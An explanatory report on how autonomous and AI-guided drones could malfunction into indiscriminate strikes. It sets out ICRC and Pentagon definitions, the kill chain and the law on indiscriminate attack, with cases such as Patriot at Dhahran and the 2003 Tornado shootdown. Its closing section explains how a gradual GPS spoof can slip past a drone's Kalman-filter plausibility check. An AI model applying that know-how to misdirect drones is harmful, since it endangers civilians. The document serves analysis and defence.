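# Whether autonomous drones could malfunction into indiscriminate attacks, and how such failures differ from human error

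## What counts as an autonomous drone, a malfunction and an indiscriminate attack

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that, after launch, selects and attacks a target without a person approving that target. Usually a person still flies an armed drone or at least chooses what it should hit. But in the war in Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and aircraft so often that both armies have moved more of the work into onboard software. That software can mislabel an object, accept a false position signal, or meet a situation its developers didn't anticipate. Many such faults would end in a crash or a miss, but some could lead to a strike on civilians, which other drones with the same software could then repeat.

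The likelihood that an autonomous drone will malfunction and attack indiscriminately depends partly on how those terms are defined. Soldiers, engineers and lawyers use "autonomous", "malfunction" and "indiscriminate" differently, so a claim can be true under one definition and false under another.

### Who selects the target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of war and advises states on it. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, sensor readings trigger a strike when they match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC's newest wording (2026) is that such weapons "can select and engage one or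 more targets without further human intervention". The ICRC has long stressed that the user therefore does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the force will land.

The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The current text, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the definition otherwise unchanged. The department also counts weapons that an operator can override as autonomous if they can attack without further input.

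Neither definition requires sophisticated software. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions (single-use armed drones that can search or wait over an area before diving on a target) and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or "lock on" to a target that a person has already defined, and so excludes most drones now flying with AI guidance.

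| Arrangement | Who selects the target | What the software does | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The pilot | Stabilises the aircraft and carries out the pilot's commands | No |
| Last-mile autonomy | The operator, who designates a specific object | Follows that object and steers the final approach | No |
| Full target selection | The software, within a category that people set beforehand | Searches, selects and attacks | Yes |

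A second set of terms describes the person's role during the attack. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, a human "on the loop" can stop it, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither. Remote control and last-mile autonomy keep a person in the loop for the choice of target. Full target selection leaves the person on the loop while the radio link works and out of it once the link fails, so jamming alone can change the category in mid-flight. Losing the link after lock-on is a smaller problem with last-mile autonomy because the operator has already chosen the target, but nobody can then call the drone back if a bus pulls up beside the target.

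An older version of the directive addressed this slide from one arrangement to the other. The Department of Defense required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost communications, must not select targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule works only if the software implements it correctly, which an observer on the ground cannot check. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* pointed out that a last-mile drone and one that selects its own target can share an airframe, a camera and a computer. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the shared hardware is one reason to expect the disagreement to last.

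### From sensor to warhead

Military planners treat an attack as a sequence of steps called the "kill chain". CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists these as acquiring, tracking, identifying and prioritising targets, timing the shot, and homing in. The stages below describe a loitering munition sent to look for armoured vehicles. Their order is typical, though real designs merge or split some of them.

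1. The sensors, usually a camera with motion sensors and often a satellite-navigation receiver, turn light, movement and radio signals into numbers, and pass on images and raw measurements.
2. The position estimator combines the measurements, or compares the ground below with stored images of terrain, and passes on a best guess of where the drone is and where it is heading.
3. The object detector, a machine-learning model that developers have trained on labelled pictures, searches each image once the drone reaches its area and passes on boxes, each with a label such as "armoured vehicle" and a score for the strength of the match.
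4. The tracker links the boxes from one image to the next and passes on the path of what it treats as a single object.
5. The attack rule checks the label, the score, the location and any other conditions that the developers wrote in, and passes on either a command to dive or nothing.
6. The warhead receives the fuse's signal and explodes, after which nobody can correct anything.

With last-mile autonomy, the operator designates the target, instead of the detector and the attack rule selecting it together. The drone still tracks the target and steers toward it, so the tracker may still switch from the designated object to one beside it.

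The military analyst Oleksii Hetman gave a plainer account in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article on AI in drones from the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The computer compares camera images with examples uploaded earlier, then adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly the drone at whatever matches. It does not understand the situation as an operator does. Small, cheap hardware is enough for this. According to Hindustan Times, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer that retails from $249 in the wreckage of Russian drones, with terrain images for navigation and code specifying what the drone should attack.

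In a simple design, each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct. If the position estimate is off by two kilometres, the detector will search the wrong village in the same way it would search the right one. The attack rule then receives a label and a score. It does not receive other information from the image, such as the presence of children beside the vehicle, unless a developer has included it.

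### Failure without a broken part

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) paper *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) takes its definition of failure from the 2012 US directive. A failure is an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or the inability of a system "to perform as intended or designed". Causes include coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor a false signal that the system treats as real), decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. An accident is a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or that does harm at a time or place nobody intended, so a drone that stops working and falls into an empty field has failed without causing an accident.

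The phrase "intended or designed" combines two different standards, because a weapon can work exactly as its engineers designed it and still do something its operator never intended. In an example from the ICRC, a commander might want an autonomous weapon to attack utility trucks because soldiers sometimes use them, but fleeing civilians drive trucks of the same shape. Suppose a civilian truck comes into view. The camera delivers a sharp image, the detector correctly reports a truck, the tracker follows it, the conditions of the attack rule are met and the warhead detonates. A technician who examined every component afterwards would find nothing to repair, because the fault was in the target profile, which described any truck when the commander meant only enemy trucks.

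UNIDIR's precedent comes from aviation, where accidents have happened even though the autopilot was working correctly, because the pilots were distracted or misunderstood what it was doing. "Malfunction" in this sense therefore means any behaviour the operator did not intend, whether the cause is a bug, a deceived sensor or an unforeseen situation. Some engineers would use the word only for broken parts, but that would exclude the case of the civilian truck, which is hard to justify if the question is who gets killed.

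### The legal test

In everyday speech an indiscriminate attack is one that hits whoever happens to be there. The legal meaning is more exact. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers three kinds of attack, which the ICRC summarises as follows:

- attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
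- attacks with a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

In each case the attack must also be of a kind that strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction. A military objective is, roughly, an object that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage at the time.

The legal meaning of "indiscriminate attack" differs from the everyday one. If a drone attacking a tank kills a dozen civilians after a fault that its user had no reason to expect, the attack may still have been lawful. But in the ICRC's view, a commander launches an indiscriminate attack by activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it, or by setting it to attack troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off. The ICRC's reasoning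 does not require that a civilian be hit.

This reading rests on the ICRC's view that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a person can exercise judgment. On this view, the user must answer for every strike that might follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active, and must take into account any risk of error, malfunction or spoofing. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what constitutes an "attack" and when it begins and ends.

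A serious defect that nobody knew about is harder to classify. The treaty's words about weapons that nobody can direct seem to concern the weapon itself, so they might cover a drone with a badly broken detector whatever its user believed. The ICRC's argument depends more on what the user could understand and predict, which would tend to excuse the first such strike and condemn the next launch. The wording quoted here does not settle whether the user's knowledge matters.

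### Why a deliberate attack is something else

Suppose a commander has a drone's detector trained to recognise city buses and sends the drone into a town, where it destroys a bus full of passengers. The drone did what the commander wanted, so it did not malfunction. The attack is also not legally "indiscriminate", because the commander directed it at civilians, which the law of war prohibits under a separate rule.

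In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Heller argues that autonomous weapons execute targeting rules people wrote before activation and decide nothing themselves, so when such a weapon kills, the people who set those rules have decided to kill. This is persuasive for the bus but less helpful for malfunctions, where someone set a rule about armoured vehicles and the drone hit an ambulance. The people who launched it may well bear responsibility, but it would be odd to say they decided to hit the ambulance. The two cases can leave identical damage, and telling them apart takes evidence about the orders or the software, which often survives only in the wreckage.

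### What a fault can lead to

A fault anywhere in the chain can produce a miss or no attack, a single wrong strike, or repeated wrong strikes.

Misses and aborted attacks are probably the most common result of a malfunction. RBC-Ukraine reported test data in which all of the first ten launches with the TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance module, hit their designated targets. A pilot in a brigade that used the module in combat said that roughly half of its first 20 strikes succeeded. The software may not have caused all the other strikes to fail, since airframes and warheads fail too. A miss is harmless only if the drone lands on empty ground, because the warhead still explodes.

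For a malfunction to cause a single wrong strike, the detector must report a target where there is none (a false positive) or the tracker must slip, and then the attack rule, the steering and the warhead must all work. One of the experts in UNN's article warned of this kind of failure, saying that a system error on a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could turn a drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians. A loitering munition destroys itself in the attack, so a fault in one such drone can cause at most one wrong strike.

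Repeated wrong strikes therefore require either a drone that carries several munitions or many drones with the same flaw. Many drones could easily share a flaw, because manufacturers copy software at almost no cost and identical detectors tend to make the same mistake on similar images. The everyday and legal senses of "indiscriminate" are also closest when wrong strikes repeat. A commander who launches 50 more drones with the same software after one unexplained strike on a civilian truck can hardly claim that the next such strike was unforeseeable.

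### What is in use in late 2026

Last-mile autonomy is now routine on both sides in Ukraine, according to Hindustan Times. It has spread because it raises the success rate of drone strikes. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, put that rate at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 percent with it. Much of that evidence came from people who buy or sell these systems, so the size of the gain is somewhat uncertain.

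Ukrainian officials claimed in the Ministry of Defence's September 2026 announcement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. They gave no absolute number and said a human still makes the decision to strike. The announcement also described a test of guidance modules from seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six manufacturers passed, which required two hits in at most three attempts.

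That is a low bar for reliability. If the attempts are independent, a module that hits 50% of the time also passes 50% of the time, and one that hits 80% of the time passes about 90% of the time. The published criteria also cover only hits and don't test whether the software leaves civilian vehicles alone. The ministry calls the final run "fully autonomous", which describes the flying, but this is last-mile autonomy by the ministry's account of who decides on the strike.

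Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced in June that an interceptor drone had destroyed a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, with 95% of the engagement automated. The headline of Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) puts the operator's part at one click. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports a senior Ukrainian air-defence officer's claim that Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones use machine vision to recognise and track targets, though he cautioned that the extent of Russia's use of AI is hard to assess. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which also reports that a revised US doctrine envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor.

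There is much less evidence that drones have selected targets entirely on their own in combat. Heller wrote in 2023 that both sides in Ukraine had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode, but conceded in a footnote that it was unclear whether anyone had switched that mode on. CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield around the end of 2024. That finding is now out of date. Hindustan Times, relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that in July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio link to an operator selected its own target over Zaporizhzhia, missed it and killed three people.

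## How small software errors produce wrong shots

Armies seldom publish the internal records needed to trace a wrong shot to its cause in software. The best-documented cases come from older equipment: an air-defence missile system, a satellite-navigation receiver and an anti-aircraft gun. In most of these cases a person still gave the order to fire, but they are relevant to drones because the software did jobs that a drone's software now does, such as predicting where a target will be, labelling it, and storing the coordinates of the next strike.

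### Coding errors, missing cases and misleading defaults

Programmers work from a specification, a written statement of what the program should do. Software can go wrong because the code departs from the specification, because the specification doesn't cover a situation, or because a default setting or display misleads the user. A hypothetical loitering munition can illustrate all three.

Suppose a drone's specification forbids any attack within 500 metres of a hospital. The navigation software reports distances in feet, but a programmer treats them as metres when comparing them with the 500-metre limit. The protected zone shrinks to about 152 metres, and the drone may attack a vehicle 200 metres from the hospital. A tester who places a simulated vehicle at 200 metres will catch this coding error, because the specification defines the correct behaviour.

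Now suppose the code correctly implements its specification, which requires ten consecutive images with a strong match before the drone dives, so that a single false reading can't trigger an attack. The camera freezes and sends the same image ten times. The detector makes the same false positive each time, and the drone dives. The specification doesn't cover repeated images, so tests based on it would probably miss the problem too.

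A misleading default can direct a drone to the wrong area before it launches. For example, an operator's tablet loses power, restarts, and fills in the search area from the previous day's mission. The operator confirms it without noticing the mistake because the two sets of coordinates look similar. The drone then searches the old area, which villagers may have re-entered overnight. The developers may have added the default to save the operator time, and a code reviewer would find it working as described.

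Real accidents are messier than these examples, and several of the cases below fit more than one description.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery, a unit with a radar, a control station and eight missile launchers, was protecting the nearby air base but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

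When the radar detected something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed radar returns only from that patch of sky, called the range gate. If an object appeared there, the computer treated it as a confirmed Scud.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The conversion therefore lost a small amount of time on every tick. GAO does not state the loss per tick, but it can be calculated from GAO's figures. After the battery had run for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the accumulated error was 0.3433 seconds, or about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. This is exactly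 the amount lost if the computer cuts off one tenth after 23 binary digits.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These are GAO's figures, and the distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as roughly 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion. According to the Army office responsible for Patriot, the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours. By proportion, the shift at 100 hours was about 250 percent.

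This kind of rounding would have done little harm in the use the designers had in mind. They built Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In Saudi Arabia, crews left it running for days against missiles that flew more than twice as fast. The Dhahran failure happened partly because nobody had planned for a battery that ran for 100 hours.

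On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift in the gate after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for that long, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike.

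The error let a missile through but did not cause a wrong shot, because the battery never fired at anything. A similar error in a drone's tracker could cause one. If the tracker's clock is off by 0.34 seconds and a car is moving at 20 metres per second, the car's predicted position is off by about 7 metres, enough to land on the next vehicle in a column. A small drone that restarts before every flight would not build up that much error. After one hour, the same rounding would shift the prediction by about 7 centimetres.

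### Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles

Twelve years later, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries did fire at the wrong targets. They shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people in total, according to the US Army. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery but hurt nobody.

The Tornado shootdown has the fullest public account. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet late on 22 March as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery.

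The Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched in self-defence. The inquiry found they had followed the rules of engagement.

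The computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its flight profile met criteria based on the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Nothing in the published summary suggests that the software misapplied the criteria, so this looks more like a fault in the specification than a coding error.

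Several other things had to go wrong. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could send encrypted IFF signals, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

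US Central Command's investigation gave more weight to the aircraft's transponder failure. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported American officials as saying that this failure had led the system to misidentify the Tornado. The British inquiry agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shot, but it also listed the criteria, the crew's training and the missing codes as contributing factors. The British account is more convincing, if only because transponders are bound to fail sometimes, and the people who design and run the missile system are responsible for deciding how to treat an aircraft that sends no signal.

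The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance across the whole war. According to its summary, the system classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other, by elimination the F/A-18, as a tactical ballistic missile. The board found that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", as many training exercises had already shown, and that air-defence units shared too little information with one another.

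The board also criticised the way Patriot operated. The procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which encourages automation bias. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in 30 days of war, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the board estimated that there were millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

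Patriot's defenders can point out that the board judged eight of its nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and called the missile defence "a substantial success". The U.S. Army Research Laboratory nevertheless described the rate of friendly fire, 18 percent of engagements, as unacceptable. That rate is consistent with engagements of two aircraft and nine missiles. Measured against 41,000 sorties, two aircraft is about 1 in 20,000. Both figures are accurate, but the 18 percent is a better guide to how far to trust the system when it recommends firing.

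The British summary also lists "autonomous" battery operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without its headquarters. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado was not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because its crew approved the launch. The mistaken label still led to a wrong strike because nearly everything the crew knew about the target came through the same system.

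### A battery change in Afghanistan

On 5 December 2001, American special forces and Afghan fighters led by Hamid Karzai held a village north of Kandahar. An American airman there meant to radio the coordinates of a Taliban position to a B-52 bomber but gave his own unit's coordinates instead, and a satellite-guided bomb hit the unit.

*First MI Soldier Killed in War on Terror (5 DEC 2001)* (Thompson, 2025), a history published by the US Army's intelligence centre, gives the official explanation that an air controller put new batteries into his GPS receiver shortly before the strike, which reset the coordinates to the unit's own location.

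A more detailed version appeared within months. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, relied on one unnamed senior defence official, who gave this sequence:

1. The controller used the receiver to work out the Taliban position in degrees, minutes and seconds for an F/A-18, which needed it in that form.
2. He calculated it again in decimal degrees, the form the B-52 crew needed, and recorded the result.
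3. The receiver's battery died, and he replaced it.
4. The receiver came back on displaying its own location, as its makers had programmed it to do.
5. He took the displayed figures for the target's and radioed them to the bomber.

Other unnamed officials gave a similar account in the *Los Angeles Times* article *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, saying the airman had failed to re-enter the target's coordinates after changing the batteries. The battery change and the reset are therefore well supported, but the detail about the two formats comes from a single source.

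Accounts of the death toll differ, though all include three American soldiers. The Pentagon first reported six Afghan deaths and Loeb reported five, but one of Karzai's bodyguards and Karzai's brother told the Los Angeles Times that about 25 had died. A Central Command spokesman said he had no reason to challenge the higher figure.

The receiver worked as designed. Displaying its own location on start-up is a sensible default for a navigation device, since a lost soldier wants to know where he is. The default becomes dangerous when the same screen also shows targets and doesn't clearly distinguish them from the user's location. Loeb's source called the mistake understandable and blamed training. Training would help, but so would a warning that the target coordinates matched the user's own position, which would have worked even if a tired user forgot his training.

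The bomb's accuracy offered no protection either, because the bomb flew to the coordinates it received. A less accurate bomb might have killed fewer people.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, eight South African army crews were firing Oerlikon 35 mm anti-aircraft guns at ground targets on the Lohatla training ground. The guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and the one at the far right jammed. Technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. According to the defence minister's statement to parliament, reported in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), the gun then swung fully to the left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

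Accounts differ on the number of shots. An early Mail & Guardian report said the gun emptied its magazines and fired hundreds of shells. The minister said that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. That works out at 7,200 to 9,600 rounds a minute, implausibly fast for a single barrel of that size, so his duration can hardly be right, though his number of shots may be. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gave eight shells in two seconds.

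People suspected the software at once because the gun had computerised controls. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, interviewed Richard Young, whose company had worked on upgrades for the army's air-defence guns in the mid-1990s. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials, and had been told that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. Young couldn't believe that the fault was purely mechanical.

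The military board of inquiry concluded that the failure was mechanical. According to the minister's account of its findings, reported by Semono (2008) in *Lekota*, the link between the lever that selects hand or motor drive and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken on gun 124. Inspectors then found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police investigation also ruled out software, according to Engelbrecht.

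The mechanical explanation is the stronger of the two, at least for why the gun swung, because the ten sheared pins are physical evidence and the crews had set the guns to manual that day, with the barrels clamped in position. Young's evidence was about trials more than a decade earlier.

A broken gearbox link does not fully explain the deaths, because it can let a gun turn, but something must also make the gun fire and the safeguards must fail to stop it. The board found no human negligence. After it reported, Young argued that end-stops, physical barriers that keep a gun within a safe arc, appeared to have been missing, and he alleged negligence. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* carried a similar objection from Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, who said that the gun also had fixed pins to limit its field of fire and demanded that the government publish the report.

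Lohatla is therefore weak evidence about software, though people may remember it as a case of a computerised gun going out of control. It does show that a weapon can attack without selecting a target. A drone with a jammed control surface or a faulty fuse could do the same, however good its target recognition.

### Drone boats in 2025

Software has also failed in more recent trials of uncrewed military craft. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat struck it and vaulted over its deck. Some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel, throwing its captain into the water. A source with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on a combination of software failures and human error.

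Reuters mentioned no live weapons in either test. The incidents are evidence that uncrewed craft can move unexpectedly, but they offer little evidence about whether the software would choose a wrong target. Still, a boat that accelerates without a command could be dangerous if it were carrying explosives towards a crowded harbour.

### Why testing does not find everything

Tests are meant to find such faults before anyone loads a warhead, but no test programme can try every combination of conditions. Suppose 20 conditions affect a drone's behaviour and each has two possible states, such as a radio link that works or doesn't, a camera that is clean or dirty, or a map that is current or old. These conditions can combine in 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, ways. At ten minutes per test flight, with no pauses, testing them all would take about 20 years.

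Simulation is faster, but it still can't test every combination when there are many conditions. Thirty yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to simulate at one per second. The order of events can matter as well, and ten events can occur in 3,628,800 different orders. In Afghanistan, the receiver's battery died after the controller had calculated the target's position but before he had read it out.

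Most faults need only a few conditions to coincide, so testers can choose a small set of tests that together include every possible pair. For 20 yes-or-no conditions, ten well-chosen tests are enough, and fewer than a hundred can cover every group of four. This improves on random testing, but it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. The Tornado inquiry found many: a dead transponder with no cockpit warning, a descent that matched broad missile criteria, unloaded codes and missing communications equipment. Running time is also hard to treat as a yes-or-no condition. A one-hour Patriot test would have shown a shift of 7 metres, which a tester might well have ignored.

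Rare errors are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a system mislabels fewer than one friendly aircraft in a million, they would need about three million error-free observations under realistic conditions. Patriot had opportunities on that scale to mislabel friendly aircraft in a single month of war, and two of them ended in shootdowns. The test of Ukrainian guidance modules described earlier allowed each manufacturer three attempts, which is too few to rule out rare errors.

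Tests also achieve little if nobody acts on the results. Exercises had exposed the weakness of the encrypted IFF system well before 2003, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix.

### What the cases share

| Case | Main error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Rounding in the clock; nobody planned for 100 hours of running | No attack on the incoming missile |
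| GPS receiver in Afghanistan, 2001 | Misleading default after a battery change | Single wrong strike |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Missile criteria too broad; no reply from the transponder | Single wrong strike |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Aircraft classified as a ballistic missile | Single wrong strike |
| Oerlikon gun at Lohatla, 2007 | Broken gearbox link, according to the board; Young disputed this | Single wrong strike, in one burst |
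| US Navy drone boats, 2025 | Software failures combined with human error | No attack; a collision and a capsized boat |

In the Patriot and GPS cases, the equipment produced a time, a symbol or a pair of coordinates that looked valid, and the next person or machine in the chain acted on it. Nothing crashed and no alarm sounded. The designers had not expected these circumstances, and the software had no way of showing that they had arisen.

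Someone had also been warned before most of the deaths. The Army had the Israeli data before Dhahran, exercises had exposed the IFF problem before the Tornado was lost, and the gun's manufacturer apparently knew of a pin failure abroad. In each case, the warning did not reach the crew in a form they could use.

The two Patriot shootdowns come closest to repeated wrong strikes, since the same type of system fired on friendly aircraft twice in one war. But the computers gave the two aircraft different labels, so it is unclear whether the same mistake caused both shootdowns. The flaws were certainly widespread. Any Patriot running the uncorrected software would have drifted in the same way as the one at Dhahran, and ten South African guns had sheared pins. The harm stayed local because the conditions that set off the flaws were local, such as one battery running for 100 hours or one gun stopping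 and being repaired. Identical drones launched together would share the same running time, the same maps and much the same surroundings, so those shared conditions could set off a hidden flaw in all of them at once.

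## How false position signals send a drone to the wrong place

Drones launched together also receive the same satellite-navigation signals, so anyone who broadcasts a false signal can push all of them off course, even if their software has no bugs. In 2026, military drones from the war in Ukraine strayed and came down in at least six countries outside the war: Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Moldova. Officials often blamed electronic warfare (jamming, spoofing and similar interference) but published little technical evidence.

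### How a drone estimates its position

A navigation satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its own location. The drone's receiver calculates its distance from the satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. It needs three satellites to fix its position and a fourth to correct for the error in its cheap clock, because an error of one microsecond shifts every distance by 300 metres. The signals are so faint when they reach the drone that a much closer transmitter can easily drown them out.

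Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Starting from a known position, the software adds up these measurements to estimate where the drone is. This needs no radio signal, but the errors accumulate. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If *a* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the estimated position is off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1,800 metres after ten.

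A third method uses a camera. The software compares a picture of the ground below with stored images, scores the similarity at many possible locations, and takes the best match as the drone's position.

Designers commonly combine these sources with a Kalman filter. The inertial sensors supply a prediction of where the drone should be, the satellite receiver or camera supplies a measurement, and the filter corrects the prediction by part of the difference:

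new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

*K* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. Along a single direction, *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the square of the prediction's typical error and *R* is the square of the measurement's. With typical errors of 10 metres for the prediction and 5 metres for the measurement, *K* is 100/125, or 0.8. If the satellite fix is 10 metres east of the prediction, the estimate moves 8 metres east.

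### Why a false signal is harder to notice than a lost one

Jamming overwhelms the receiver with noise until it can no longer fix a position, as Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) explains, while spoofing replaces the real signal with a stronger counterfeit. Jamming can also cut the drone's radio link, but the loss of satellite navigation is obvious because the receiver stops reporting a position, and the software can switch to the drone's inertial sensors and camera. A spoofed receiver, however, keeps reporting positions, and the signal may look strong and healthy.

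The software can still check whether a reported position is plausible by comparing it with the prediction. In the example above, the two should typically differ by about 11 metres, the square root of *P* + *R*. A designer might have the software reject any measurement more than three times that distance, about 34 metres, from the prediction. A sudden jump of 500 metres would fail this check.

A gradual error can pass this check. Suppose the receiver reports a position every second, and each report is one metre further from the drone's true position than the last. The first false report differs from the prediction by only one metre, so the filter accepts it and moves the estimate 0.8 metres in the wrong direction. The next prediction starts from that shifted estimate, so the check compares the next false report with a prediction that is already wrong. If *K* stays the same, the difference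 between report and prediction settles at 1.25 metres, far below the threshold, while the error in the estimate keeps growing. After ten minutes the drone is about 600 metres from where its software places it.

One remedy is to keep a second position estimate that uses only the inertial sensors. The gap between the two estimates would grow to 600 metres. But the inertial sensors described above could be off by 1,800 metres after ten minutes, so the software couldn't determine which estimate was wrong. More accurate inertial sensors would help, but they cost more.

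### The Texas test and Iran's claim

On 19 June 2012, Todd Humphreys, an engineering professor, and his students showed US officials that they could spoof a flying drone by sending it false GPS signals. The Department of Homeland Security had invited them to White Sands in New Mexico, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). They had already tried the idea on campus. Marine Corps Times' *School 'Spoofs' Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012) reported that the officials were sceptical and that the spoofing device had cost less than $1,000 to build.

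The target was a small helicopter drone that the university owned. In *Drone Hack*, their own account, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys describe how a radio signal from half a mile away made the drone's GPS receiver report that the drone was rising straight up. The autopilot responded by descending. According to AIN (2012), an aviation news service, a manual override stopped the descent 10 feet above the ground.

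The drone descended because an autopilot steers to cancel the error it measures, and the same thing happens horizontally. If the estimated position is three kilometres east of the true one, a drone flying to fixed coordinates ends up three kilometres west of its target.

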